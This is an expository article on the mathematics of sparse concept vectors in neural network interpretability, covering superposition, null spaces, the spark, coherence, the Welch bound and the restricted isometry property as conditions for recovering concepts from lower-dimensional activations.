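# Sparse concept vectors and why they can be decoded after projection to fewer dimensions

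## What it means for a concept vector to be sparse

A neural network processes an input, such as a passage of text, in a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called its activations. Interpretability researchers, who study what trained networks compute internally, want to use these numbers to tell which concepts the input contains, for example, whether the text is about a cat or is in French. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, asks how a network with only thousands of dimensions per layer can represent the millions of concepts it seems to have learned. With so few numbers, most concepts cannot have one to themselves.

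In the usual account, each concept has a direction in the space of activations, the directions can overlap, and any one input is assumed to involve few concepts. A vector is *sparse* if few of its coordinates are non-zero. Under suitable conditions, one can recover a long sparse vector from a much shorter list of numbers, which is impossible for long vectors in general. Whether recovery is possible therefore depends on which vector is sparse, and in which coordinates.

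### The model h = Wz

Suppose that a text can express N = 1,000,000 concepts. Its *concept vector* z is a list of a million numbers, one for the strength of each concept. If coordinate 1 stands for cats and coordinate 2 for cheerfulness, a text about a cheerful cat might have z₁ = 1, z₂ = 0.7, and zeros in the other 999,998 coordinates. A real text would also have nonzero coordinates for concepts such as English and animals, but the number of nonzero coordinates could still be tiny next to a million. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) treat a concept as a function that assigns a number to every text, so its value depends only on the text and not on any network.

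A vector is a list of numbers, called its coordinates. Vectors with a million coordinates form a million-dimensional space, here called *concept space*, with one axis for each concept. Moving along an axis changes the strength of that concept and leaves the others unchanged. The vectors of length 1 along the axes, e₁, e₂ and so on, form a *basis*, which means that every vector in the space is a weighted sum of them in exactly one way. For the cheerful cat, z = e₁ + 0.7e₂. The *support* of a vector is the set of positions where its coordinates are not zero, and a vector is *k-sparse* if its support has at most k members. The support of z is {1, 2}, so z is 2-sparse.

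The layer produces only m numbers, say 4,000. They make up the *activation vector* h, and the model relates the two vectors by

h = Wz,

where the *projection matrix* W has m rows and N columns. Column i, written wᵢ, is the vector to which W sends the axis vector eᵢ. It is the *concept direction* of concept i. Multiplying out gives h = z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + …, with N terms in the sum, and for the cheerful cat all but two of them vanish: h = w₁ + 0.7w₂. The map is linear, which means that the output for a sum of two concept vectors is the sum of their outputs, and that doubling z doubles h. (Mathematicians often reserve "projection" for a linear map whose second application changes nothing. The looser sense, any linear map into fewer dimensions, is the one that applies to W.)

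Only the last step, from z to h, is linear. Whether a text is about a cat is a complicated function of its words, and Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) note in *Toy Models of Superposition* that the concepts are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the input. The network holds h. The list of a million numbers, z, is the theory's description of the input, and the model does not imply that the network stores this list anywhere.

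Five concepts can be projected to two dimensions with their directions 72 degrees apart, as in a regular pentagon, so that w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0.31, 0.95). An input with only concepts 1 and 2, each at strength 1, gives h = (1.31, 0.95). Measuring h along w₁ yields 1.31 instead of 1, as Levine computes. The excess of 0.31 is *interference*, the contribution of concept 2 to the readout of concept 1. With all five concepts at strength 1, the directions cancel and h = (0, 0). An input with no concepts gives the same h, so no procedure can tell from h which of the two inputs produced it.

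### Three things called a concept vector

Interpretability researchers use "concept vector" for several objects, including z, the code of a single input. Sparsity in z means that the input involves few concepts, and the arguments about decoding concern this kind of sparsity.

Many papers instead use "concept vector" to mean the concept direction w₁, the direction for "cat" in activation space. This direction has 4,000 coordinates, and the model doesn't require any of them to be zero. If most of them were zero, only a few neurons would carry the concept, which is a separate matter from how many concepts an input has. In concept space, w₁ corresponds to e₁, which is 1-sparse, but every concept is 1-sparse there by construction, so we learn nothing about a concept from this.

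Some directions in concept space combine several concepts. "Cheerful cat" is e₁ + e₂, a 2-sparse direction. A direction for pets might combine a few dozen axes, and one for positive sentiment might combine thousands. Researchers often build a direction for gender by subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "woman". If each word has a k-sparse code, the difference has at most 2k non-zero coordinates. W projects such a combination v to Wv, which is a list of 4,000 numbers like any other concept direction in activation space. Since W has more columns than rows, infinitely many different v give the same Wv. A direction in activation space is therefore "sparse in concepts" if at least one sparse v produces it, and whether one does depends on W.

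The vector of weights that best reads a concept from h may differ from the concept direction. Garg and colleagues call the first a "probe vector" and the second a "representation vector".

### Sparsity depends on the basis

Rotating a vector preserves its information but can change how many of its coordinates are non-zero. The vector (1, 0) lies along one axis of the plane and is 1-sparse. Rotating it by 45 degrees gives approximately (0.71, 0.71), which has two non-zero coordinates. Its length is still 1, and rotating it back restores the original exactly. In a million dimensions, a suitable rotation can turn a unit vector along one axis into one whose coordinates all equal 0.001.

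The Fourier transform provides a less artificial example. It rewrites a signal over time as a sum of waves of different frequencies. A single spike has one non-zero coordinate in the time basis, but in the frequency basis all its coordinates are non-zero and equal in magnitude. *Robust Uncertainty Principles* (Candes, Romberg and Tao, 2004) connects its results to the principle that a signal can hardly be concentrated in both time and frequency at once. Its extreme example is a comb of evenly spaced spikes, which the transform turns into another comb. For a signal of length 1,000,000, the comb has 1,000 non-zero coordinates in each basis.

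People confuse two bases in neural networks, concepts and neurons. A neuron is one coordinate of a layer, so the axes of h are neurons, while the axes of z are concepts. The number of active neurons does not measure the number of active concepts. The cheerful cat has two active concepts out of a million, but w₁ + 0.7w₂ may well have 4,000 non-zero entries, and so 4,000 active neurons. Conversely, if the directions for cats, bridges and tax law all lay along neuron 7, a text about all three would activate three concepts but only one neuron.

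Sometimes the neuron axes have no special meaning. Elhage and colleagues point out that one can multiply a word embedding, the vector that represents a word in a model, by any invertible matrix and put the inverse into the weights that follow. The model still computes the same outputs, but every axis has a different meaning. If a layer applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately, one can't change the axes freely in this way. The axes may then align with concepts, but this isn't guaranteed.

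### Superposition and polysemantic neurons

*Polysemantic* neurons, which respond to several unrelated concepts, helped motivate the theory of *superposition*, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, along overlapping directions from which the concepts can still be read. But neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows with the same 45-degree rotation. If two concepts start on the two neurons of a two-dimensional layer, the rotation moves their directions to (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), and each neuron then responds to both concepts. The directions are still at right angles, so neither concept interferes with the other.

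Superposition makes some neurons polysemantic, although finding polysemantic neurons does not establish superposition. If N concepts have non-zero directions in m neurons and N exceeds m, at least two concepts must share a neuron, because each direction needs a non-zero entry in at least one neuron.

Shi and colleagues' definition requires that the concepts can still be read from the layer. This condition matters because anyone can write down a million directions in 4,000 dimensions. Their smallest example shows why meeting it depends on sparsity. Two concepts, each either absent (0) or present (1), share one dimension with directions 1 and −1, so that h = z₁ − z₂. The decoder estimates z₁ as h when h is positive and z₂ as −h when h is negative, and otherwise returns zero. It errs only when both concepts are present and cancel. If each is present independently with probability p, this happens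 on a fraction p² of inputs, and the decoder accounts for a fraction 1 − p/(1 − p) of the variance of each concept. At p = 0.01, it errs on one input in 10,000 and accounts for 99% of the variance. At p = 0.5, it accounts for none of the variance. The matrix of directions, W, is the same in both cases, so whether a layer holds two concepts in superposition depends on both their directions and how often they occur.

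### Exact, approximate and rare

Exact k-sparsity requires entries that are exactly zero, and measured values seldom are. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, Olshausen and Field (1996) used a looser definition, in which most coefficients are near zero and "only a few coefficients carry the load". They expressed this as a penalty that is lower for a vector along an axis than for an equally long vector between axes. One of their penalties, the sum of absolute values, is 1 for (1, 0) and 1.41 for the rotated vector (0.71, 0.71).

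A vector is approximately sparse only if its tail is small as a whole, and many tiny coordinates can add up to a large tail. For example, if we add 0.001 to each of the 999,998 zero coordinates of the cheerful cat, the squared length of the tail is about 1.0, compared with 1.49 for the other two coordinates. If we add 0.0001 instead, the tail's squared length falls to 0.01, and the 2-sparse vector is a good approximation.

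Having few active concepts per input is also a different condition from having concepts that are rarely active. The first limits how many entries of each z are nonzero. The second limits how often each entry is nonzero across many inputs. Elhage and colleagues used the second for their synthetic data, where each concept is zero with a fixed probability. If a million concepts are each active on one input in 1,000, an average input still has 1,000 active concepts. At one input in 100,000, the average drops to 10. If the concepts occur independently, about 42% of inputs then have more than 10 active concepts, though fewer than 2 in 1,000 have more than 20.

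That calculation depends on independence. If all million concepts were active together on one input in 100,000 and absent from all the others, each would be just as rare and the average would still be 10, but the concept vector would not be sparse on any input where concepts are active. A concept such as "written in English" can be active on almost every input and still leave the vectors sparse, since it adds only one to the count. If every input has at most k active concepts out of N, the average concept is active on at most a fraction k/N of inputs, but individual concepts can be far more common.

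A rare concept seldom interferes with others, but its direction is harder to learn because few examples contain it. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah described a search that found 13 million features in one of the company's Claude models. These included features for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but Claude could also answer questions about small coffee shops and street intersections there. He inferred from this that at least a hundred times as many features remained to be found, each correspondingly rarer.

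### The linear representation hypothesis

For a trained network, h = Wz is an empirical claim. The weak form of the *linear representation hypothesis* states that activation vectors are, at least approximately, sums of concept directions weighted by the strengths of the concepts. If the weights can take any values, then any 4,000 directions, none of which is a weighted sum of the others, can exactly reproduce every vector in a 4,000-dimensional activation space, whatever the network computes. The hypothesis becomes informative when the weights must match quantities determined by the text, or when they must be sparse.

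Two regularities follow from it. The contributions of different concepts add up, which Olah named "composition as addition", and a stronger concept contributes a longer vector in the same direction, which he named "intensity as scaling". Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, tested composition as addition on an image network. Adding the network's activations for a picture of an elephant to those for a picture of a pink ball gave roughly its activations for a picture of both. Across ten such examples, the match was clearly better than their baseline for the activations but not for the raw pixels. Ten examples can show that additivity occurs, but they give little evidence of how general it is.

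This form of the hypothesis allows a concept to be more than a single number. Elhage and colleagues had defined linear representations as having one direction per concept. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels et al., 2024) then described multi-dimensional features, and Olah conceded that the earlier wording had conflated linearity with one-dimensionality. The days of the week, for example, might form a continuous loop, with midnight on Tuesday between Tuesday and Wednesday. In h = Wz, such a concept would occupy two or more axes of z that become active together.

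Writers also differ in how strong a claim they make. Lewis Smith, in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), separates the "weak" claim that some or many of a network's features are directions from the "strong" claim that nearly all are. He thought the weak claim was well supported and the strong one speculative, and in a later review of his post he wished he had been firmer against the strong one. If the strong claim is false, Wz accounts for only part of h. Garg and colleagues use "linear accessibility" for a separate claim, that a fixed weighted sum of activations can read each concept back, which does not follow from h = Wz.

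### Where the idea comes from

The assumption that a few elements out of many are enough to describe an input came to this line of work from the study of vision. Olshausen and Field fitted small patches of natural photographs as weighted sums of learned patterns, penalizing weights spread over many patterns, and obtained localized, oriented patterns like those that cells in the primary visual cortex respond to. Their *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997) considered codes with more elements than the input has effective dimensions, where the patterns must overlap. Candes and colleagues showed in 2004 that a signal with few spikes can, with high probability, be recovered exactly from a random subset of its frequencies. They also perfectly reconstructed a standard medical test image from samples along 22 lines; that image is sparse in the differences between neighbouring pixels,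 not in the pixels themselves. By 2006 this work had grown into the theory of compressed sensing. In *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, Arora, Li and colleagues (2016) applied sparse coding to language. They showed that a word's embedding adds its several senses together, and that sparse coding approximately recovers them using about 2,000 shared "discourse atoms". Elhage and colleagues made the link to compressed sensing explicit for neural networks in 2022, and from 2023 interpretability researchers trained sparse autoencoders to find such codes in language models. Compressed sensing assumes that W is known, but, as Levine stresses, a trained network comes without a list of its concept directions, so researchers have to estimate W and z together from the activations.

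## Which vectors survive a projection

Knowing W exactly is generally not enough to recover the concept vector z from the activation vector h. The equation h = Wz is a system of m equations, one for each dimension of the layer, in N unknowns. With m = 4,000 and N = 1,000,000, there are far too few equations to determine z without other information about it.

### The null space

The *null space* of W is the set of vectors v for which Wv = 0. Each of the m equations in Wv = 0 removes at most one dimension from the N-dimensional concept space, so the null space has at least N − m dimensions. In the running example, it has at least 996,000 of the million dimensions.

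If v is a non-zero vector in the null space of W, then W(z + cv) = Wz + cWv = Wz for every real number c. Every concept vector therefore shares its activation vector with infinitely many others. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument for the activations of language models. No decoder, linear or nonlinear, can determine from the activation vector alone which concept vector produced it.

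Recovering z from h = Wz requires ruling out some concept vectors in advance. Suppose z must belong to a set of admissible vectors. Two different admissible vectors z and z′ *collide* if Wz = Wz′, which means that their difference z − z′ is in the null space of W. So h determines z if no two admissible vectors collide. *An algebraic perspective on integer sparse recovery* (Fukshansky, Needell and Sudakov, 2018) states the problem in this general form, with sparsity as one of several restrictions on the admissible vectors.

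### Sparse vectors and the spark

The difference of two k-sparse vectors has at most 2k non-zero coordinates, so if W sends no non-zero 2k-sparse vector to zero, it maps different k-sparse vectors to different projections.

The converse also holds. Suppose W sends some non-zero 2k-sparse vector v to zero. Split the support of v into two parts with at most k positions each. Let a equal v on the first part and b equal −v on the second, with both zero elsewhere. Then a − b = v, so a and b are different k-sparse vectors, but Wa = Wb, so they have the same activation vector. Therefore, W keeps all k-sparse vectors distinct exactly when its null space contains no non-zero 2k-sparse vector.

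The two parts need not be equal. *Spark-Level Sparsity and the ℓ1 Tail Minimization* (Lai, Li and Mondo, 2016) gives an example with m = 64 and N = 128. Any 65 columns of such a matrix are linearly dependent, meaning that some weighted sum of them, with weights that are not all zero, equals zero. In the example, the null vector splits into a vector with 50 non-zero coordinates and one with 15, and both give the same measurements. A decoder that always chose the sparser vector would be wrong whenever the 50-sparse vector was the true one.

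The *spark* of W is the smallest number of columns that are linearly dependent. Equivalently, it is the smallest number of non-zero coordinates that a non-zero vector in the null space can have, so the condition for k-sparse vectors becomes

spark(W) > 2k.

*Sparsity-Aware Learning and Compressed Sensing* (2012) credits the name "spark" to a 2003 paper by Donoho and Elad. The rank is the largest number of columns that are linearly independent, and the spark can be much smaller. One matrix in the overview has rank 4 and spark 3. If two of our million concepts had parallel directions, the spark would be at most 2 whatever the rank, and even some 1-sparse vectors would have the same projection. Any m + 1 vectors in m dimensions are linearly dependent, so the spark is at most m + 1 when N is larger than m, as it is here. Keeping every k-sparse vector distinct therefore requires 2k ≤ m.

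The spark also gives a way to check a decoder's answer. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) proves that if a solution of h = Wz has fewer than spark(W)/2 non-zero coordinates, every other solution has more than spark(W)/2. This is because any two solutions differ by a null vector of W, which has at least spark(W) non-zero coordinates, and each of these must be non-zero in at least one of the two solutions. However, nobody knows a fast general way to compute the spark. Confirming by direct search that a million directions keep all 10-sparse vectors distinct would require examining every set of 20 columns, and there are about 4 × 10¹⁰¹ such sets.

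For the five concepts in a regular pentagon, the spark is 3, because no two of the directions are parallel and any three vectors in a plane are linearly dependent. The projection therefore keeps all 1-sparse vectors distinct, but not all 2-sparse vectors. For example, the two neighbours of w₁ add up to 0.62w₁, so an input with both neighbouring concepts at strength 1 gives the same h as an input with concept 1 alone at strength 0.62.

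### Three directions in a plane

Three concepts in two dimensions are enough to show every step. Place their directions 120 degrees apart:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87),

where 0.87 stands for half the square root of 3. Adding them gives w₁ + w₂ + w₃ = (0, 0), so (1, 1, 1) is in the null space. Since w₁ and w₂ are not parallel, the two equations in Wv = 0 are independent and leave a null space of just 3 − 2 = 1 dimension. It consists of the vectors (t, t, t) and nothing else. Two concept vectors collide exactly when one results from adding the same number to all three coordinates of the other.

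The activation vector therefore determines the differences between coordinates, such as z₁ − z₂, but not a constant added to all of them. For example, (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, −1) differ by (1, 1, 1), so they give the same activation vector, w₁ + w₂ = −w₃ = (0.5, 0.87). The first vector is 2-sparse and the second is 1-sparse. This is consistent with the spark of 3, which guarantees unique decoding only for 1-sparse vectors.

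Now suppose that no coordinate can be negative. This is natural if a coordinate measures how strongly a concept is present, with zero meaning absent. It excludes (0, 0, −1) and also every collision between vectors with at most two active concepts. To see why, suppose two different vectors z and z′ of this kind collide. Then z = z′ + (t, t, t) for some nonzero t, and we can label the vectors so that t is positive. Every coordinate of z′ is at least zero, so every coordinate of z is at least t. All three concepts are then active in z, which contradicts the assumption that at most two are.

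A decoder can use the same fact by taking any solution of h = Wz, even one with negative coordinates, and subtracting the smallest coordinate from all three. For example, (0, 0, −1) becomes (1, 1, 0). The result has at least one zero and no negative coordinates, so it is the only admissible solution.

The argument fails with three active concepts, since (1, 1, 1) gives h = (0, 0), the same as an input with no concepts. Decoding (1, 1, 0) also requires the assumption that at most two concepts are active, because (2, 2, 1) gives the same h.

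### What non-negative coordinates add

If two different non-negative vectors z and z′ have the same projection, then z − z′ is a null vector that is positive only where z is active and negative only where z′ is active. Non-negative k-sparse vectors therefore stay distinct exactly when every non-zero null vector has more than k positive coordinates or more than k negative ones. The null vector (1, 1, 1) has three positive coordinates, so it cannot be the difference between two non-negative 2-sparse vectors.

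The two-concept example from Shi and colleagues, h = z₁ − z₂, follows the same pattern. Its null space consists of the multiples of (1, 1), which has two positive coordinates and no negative ones, so non-negative vectors with at most one active concept stay distinct.

Requiring vectors to be non-negative doesn't always help. In the pentagon, the null vector (−0.62, 1, 0, 0, 1) has two positive coordinates and one negative one, and the collision found above is between non-negative vectors, so the requirement doesn't rule it out.

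*A Unique "Nonnegative" Solution to an Underdetermined System* (Wang, Xu and Tang, 2010) gives conditions required for a sparse vector to be the only non-negative solution, sparse or not. Every non-zero null vector must have more than k positive coordinates and more than k negative ones, and m must be at least 2k + 1. The directions must also all point to one side, meaning that some vector has a positive inner product with each of them. Three directions at 120 degrees to each other fail this test because they surround the origin. A non-negative combination of them with non-zero coefficients equals zero, and adding those coefficients to any concept vector gives another non-negative solution.

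Random directions usually surround the origin. If the entries of W are independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero, and the number of dimensions m stays below half the number of concepts N as both grow, the probability of this approaches 1. At 4,000 dimensions and a million concepts, other non-negative vectors would almost certainly have the same projection as the empty vector. But Wang and colleagues prove that for a random matrix of zeros and ones, with an extra row of ones, a non-negative vector can be the only solution even when its number of active concepts is proportional to N, if m is a fixed fraction of N.

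### Every sparse vector or almost every one

Directions in m dimensions are in *general position* if any m of them are linearly independent. Directions drawn at random from a continuous distribution are in general position with probability 1. The spark then has its largest possible value, m + 1, so all k-sparse vectors stay distinct when 2k ≤ m. In 4,000 dimensions, up to 2,000 concepts can be active.

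Beyond that point, some k-sparse vectors have the same projection, but Lai and colleagues show that almost every k-sparse vector is still the only k-sparse solution for its projection as long as k is less than m. Here "almost every" means that, for any fixed set of k active concepts, the exceptions have zero volume in the k-dimensional space of possible strengths, just as a line has zero area in a plane.

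For example, suppose there are four concept directions in three dimensions. Inputs with concepts 1 and 2 active produce activation vectors in the plane through w₁ and w₂, while inputs with concepts 3 and 4 active produce vectors in a different plane, through w₃ and w₄. Both planes pass through the origin, so they meet in a line. An activation vector on that line has two 2-sparse explanations, one using w₁ and w₂ and the other using w₃ and w₄. A point chosen at random in the first plane is almost surely not on the line.

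The same reasoning works in any dimension. Let S be the true support, with k members, and let T be another possible support with at most k. If S and T together contain at most m concepts, their directions are linearly independent and no collision is possible. If they contain more than m, their directions span all m dimensions. The directions in T span at most k dimensions, fewer than m, so at least one direction in S lies outside their span. The strengths on S that give an activation vector also obtainable from T then form a lower-dimensional set, which has zero volume. There are finitely many choices of T, so the union of these sets also has zero volume.

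The result fails at k = m, because any m independent directions can be combined to produce every activation vector. For k below m, recovery can also work in practice. With random directions, m = 64 and N = 128, Lai and colleagues' search procedure recovered vectors with more than 32 non-zero coordinates.

For a trained network, though, the "almost every" guarantee is weaker than it sounds. It assumes that concept strengths vary continuously. If every concept were either absent or present at strength exactly 1, the set of possible concept vectors would have zero volume, and the theorem would not rule out that all of them were exceptions. The guarantee also assumes that we know h exactly. For a vector near an exceptional set, another sparse vector gives nearly the same h, and with a million concepts there are a huge number of sparse vectors that might do so. Tolerating noise requires a stronger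 condition on W and, for a given k, more dimensions than this count gives.

### Whether the vector has to be sparse

A vector can use many axes and still be recoverable, for example if it is known to lie in a suitable subspace. In the 120-degree example, suppose that the coordinates of z always sum to zero, as in (1, 1, −2). The coordinates of the difference between two such vectors also sum to zero. Two different vectors collide only if their difference is (t, t, t) for some non-zero t, and those coordinates sum to 3t. So no two of these vectors collide, even though all three coordinates can be non-zero.

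Suppose the concept vectors lie in a known subspace of d dimensions. The difference of any two vectors in the subspace is also in the subspace, so they all stay distinct after projection if the subspace meets the null space of W only at zero. For W in general position relative to the subspace, this holds whenever d ≤ m. A concept vector could then have a million non-zero coordinates and still be recoverable from 4,000 numbers by solving linear equations, because 4,000 numbers are enough to specify a vector in the subspace.

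Vectors of zeros and ones are another counterexample, because a single measurement can be enough to recover them. If m = 1 and the concept directions are the numbers 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, then h is the sum of the directions whose entries in z are 1. Each whole number is a sum of distinct powers of two in exactly one way, so h determines z. With four concepts, h = 13 can only be 1 + 4 + 8, so z = (1, 0, 1, 1).

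The powers of two are convenient but not essential. The difference of two binary vectors has entries −1, 0 and 1, so there are only finitely many differences. A matrix with continuous random entries sends any given non-zero difference to zero with probability 0, so it keeps all 2ᴺ vectors distinct with probability 1. The 120-degree directions are an exception. They sum to zero, so (1, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 0) collide. Fukshansky and colleagues note a similar result for vectors with rational coordinates. The single row (1, √2) keeps all pairs of rational numbers distinct because √2 is irrational, so a + b√2 is zero for rational a and b only when both are zero.

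Distinct images can still be extremely close together. With 100 concepts and a single row of weights between 0 and 1, about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible sums lie between 0 and 100, so at least two of them are within 10⁻²⁸ of each other.

Even with thousands of dimensions, two very different concept vectors can have almost the same projection. *Balancing Gaussian vectors in high dimension* (2019) considers sums in which each of N random Gaussian directions receives a plus or a minus sign. When N is much larger than m, some choice of signs makes every coordinate of the sum as small as about √(πN/2) · 2^(−N/m). For a million directions in 4,000 dimensions, this is roughly 7 × 10⁻⁷³, while a typical choice of signs gives coordinates of around 1,000. Put the concepts with plus signs in one vector of zeros and ones and those with minus signs in another. These two vectors differ in every entry, but their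 activation vectors differ only by the tiny signed sum, which rounding in ordinary computer arithmetic would erase.

For recovery under noise, the images of different admissible vectors must be some minimum distance apart. If every two images are more than C apart, a decoder that picks the admissible vector with the nearest image is correct whenever the noise has length at most C/2. Suitable matrices provide this gap for sparse vectors, but sparsity alone does not guarantee it.

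Decoding dense vectors of zeros and ones is also computationally hard. With one measurement, the task is to find which of N numbers add up to a given total. This is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only as a power of the input size. Trying every subset of 100 numbers would take about 10³⁰ trials.

Random cases can be easier than the worst case, however. In the 1980s, Lagarias and Odlyzko showed that if the numbers are random and long enough, a polynomial-time algorithm finds the subset with high probability. *Inference in High-Dimensional Linear Regression via Lattice Basis Reduction* (Gamarnik, Kızıldağ and Zadik, 2019) extends this result to continuous random weights, to vectors of fractions with a common denominator, and to small amounts of noise. But the original result requires more than N²/2 binary digits for each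 number. For a million concepts, a single weight would take about 60 gigabytes, so the computation can be feasible in principle, but at a precision that no neural network has.

A more practical method lets every coordinate take any value between 0 and 1 and finds a solution by linear programming. It succeeds if the true vector is the only solution. *Counting the Faces of Randomly-Projected Hypercubes and Orthants, with Applications* (Donoho and Tanner, 2008) calculates how often this happens for a broad class of random matrices. For large N, the method recovers nearly all vectors of zeros and ones when m is above N/2 and almost none when m is below it. At N = 3 and m = 2, the formula gives six out of eight. This matches the example with directions 120 degrees apart, where only (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1) fail, because both project to the same point as (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). A million concepts would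 need more than 500,000 dimensions, so the method is no use for a layer with 4,000.

Some restriction on the admissible vectors is therefore necessary, and sparsity is one of several that work. Unlike restriction to a known subspace, sparsity doesn't require anyone to decide in advance which concepts will be active. If the k active concepts were known beforehand, k independent directions would be enough to recover their strengths, instead of 2k. Sparsity allows any k concepts to be active. For k = 2 and a million concepts, the admissible vectors fill about 500 billion different planes in concept space, including one for cheerful cats and another for French tax law. Restricting the coordinates to zeros and ones also leaves the choice of concepts open, but it fixes their strengths, so it would exclude a cat whose cheerfulness is 0.7.

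## How many dimensions sparse vectors need

2k dimensions are enough to give different k-sparse vectors different projections, but these projections may be very close together. For example, if the directions for "cat" and "lynx" are 1 degree apart, the projections of the two concepts' axis vectors are only 0.017 apart, so an error of 0.009 in the activation vector can leave it closer to the wrong projection.

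To allow decoding under noise, W has to keep sparse vectors apart by a safe margin. Write ‖v‖ for the length of a vector v, and suppose there is a number c > 0 such that

‖Wz − Wz′‖ ≥ c‖z − z′‖

for all k-sparse z and z′. Suppose also that h = Wz + r, where r has length at most ε. The vector r stands for whatever Wz leaves out, such as rounding errors or activity that belongs to no concept. A decoder could search for a k-sparse vector whose projection is within ε of h. At least one exists, because z qualifies. Whichever one the decoder finds, its projection is within 2ε of Wz, so the vector itself is within 2ε/c of z. With c = 0.5, for example, the error is at most four times the noise. The number of dimensions must therefore be large enough to keep c well above zero as N and k grow.

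### Coherence

Assume from here on that every concept direction has length 1, which we can arrange by rescaling the coordinates of z. The *coherence* of W, written μ, is the largest absolute inner product between two different concept directions. It is zero only if all the directions are at right angles, which is impossible when N exceeds m. Donoho and Elad (2003), in *Optimally sparse representation in general (nonorthogonal) dictionaries via ℓ1 minimization*, used coherence to guarantee recovery. If

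k < (1 + 1/μ)/2,

then a k-sparse z is the sparsest solution of h = Wz, and no other solution is as sparse. It is also the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values, which a computer can find efficiently.

The uniqueness part takes a few lines to prove. Let v be the difference of two k-sparse vectors, so that v has at most 2k non-zero coordinates. Multiplying out ‖Wv‖² gives the sum of the squares vᵢ², which is ‖v‖², plus a cross term vᵢvⱼ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩ for every ordered pair of different active concepts. Each cross term is at least −μ|vᵢvⱼ|, and for 2k numbers the products |vᵢvⱼ| add up to at most (2k − 1)‖v‖². Therefore

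‖Wv‖² ≥ (1 − (2k − 1)μ)‖v‖².

The right-hand side is positive exactly when k < (1 + 1/μ)/2. Then no non-zero 2k-sparse vector projects to zero, and the margin c is at least √(1 − (2k − 1)μ).

Coherence is easy to compute, unlike the spark, and *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals* (Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad, 2009) presents it as a simpler way to guarantee uniqueness. Computing it for 16,384 directions takes about 134 million inner products, which is a small computation.

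### The Welch bound

No arrangement of directions can make the coherence arbitrarily small. Collect all the inner products ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩ in an N-by-N matrix G = WᵀW, whose diagonal entries are all 1. The eigenvalues of G, which are the factors by which it stretches vectors along its principal axes, add up to the sum of the diagonal, N. At most m of them are non-zero, because W has only m rows. The squares of all the entries of G add up to the same total as the squared eigenvalues. For a fixed sum N spread over m eigenvalues, this total is smallest when each equals N/m, so it is at least N²/m. Subtracting the N diagonal entries leaves at least N(N − m)/m for the N(N − 1) entries off the diagonal. The largest squared entry is at least the average one, so

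μ ≥ √((N − m)/(m(N − 1))).

This is the *Welch bound*. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* that the directions attain it only if they form an equiangular tight frame, a highly symmetric arrangement in which every pair has the same absolute inner product. Three directions 120 degrees apart attain the bound, with μ = 0.5. The five directions of a regular pentagon do not, since their coherence is 0.81 and the bound is 0.61.

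For N = 16,384 concepts in m = 2,304 dimensions, the bound gives μ ≥ 0.0193, so 1/μ is at most 51.8 and the certificate covers at most 26 active concepts. At 26 it guarantees a margin c of only 0.12, compared with 0.72 at 13. *Stable Recovery of Sparse Overcomplete Representations in the Presence of Noise* (Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov, 2006) proved that low coherence and enough sparsity keep the decoding error proportional to the noise. *Stable Signal Recovery from Incomplete and Inaccurate Measurements* (Candes, Romberg and Tao, 2005) gives the limit on active concepts for that result as (1 + 1/μ)/4, which is at most 13 here.

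When the number of concepts N is much larger than the number of dimensions m, the Welch lower bound on coherence is close to 1/√m, so the certificate covers at most about √m/2 simultaneously active concepts. For a million concepts in 4,000 dimensions, that limit is 32. *The Sparsity Gap* (2010) observes that coherence cannot fall much below 1/√m even at N = 2m.

These figures assume the best conceivable arrangement of directions, and random directions do considerably worse. In 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have an inner product of about 0.02 in absolute value, but the largest among 134 million pairs is about 0.12. With a maximum of 0.12, the certificate covers only up to 4 active concepts.

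For some projections, the limit of order √m comes from the projection itself, not from a weakness in the proof. Suppose a layer with 1,000,000 dimensions has two million concept directions, made up of the million single spikes and the million waves of the Fourier transform (whose entries are complex numbers). The inner product of each spike with each wave has absolute value 0.001, which is the lowest coherence that two joined bases of this size can have. At this coherence, the certificate covers 500 active concepts. The comb described earlier is both a sum of 1,000 spikes and a sum of 1,000 waves, so two different 1,000-sparse concept vectors have exactly the same projection. A guarantee based only on the coherence of W therefore cannot, in general, reach √m active concepts.

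Such a collision requires a thousand small overlaps to add up, but for most sets of concepts they partly cancel. Ivanitskiy and colleagues make this precise for concepts that are either absent or present, and for a decoder that takes the inner product of h with each direction once and applies a threshold. If the directions form an equiangular tight frame, the decoder finds every set of up to about √m active concepts. If they form a nearly tight frame with low coherence, it finds a random set of up to about m/log N active concepts with high probability.

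### The restricted isometry property

To get past √m for all sparse vectors, we need a condition on whole sums of directions and not only on pairs. Candes and Tao introduced the *restricted isometry property*. W has this property of order k, with a constant δ between 0 and 1, if

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Wz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every k-sparse z. The smallest δ for which this holds is δₖ. If δₖ is small, any k concept directions behave almost like perpendicular vectors of length 1.

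Decoding k-sparse vectors depends on the property at order 2k, because the difference of two k-sparse vectors has at most 2k nonzero entries. The margin c is then at least √(1 − δ₂ₖ). For unit-length directions, δ₂ equals the coherence μ, and the calculation above shows that δₖ is at most (k − 1)μ. The true value of δₖ can be much lower, because the calculation leaves out any cancellation among the overlaps.

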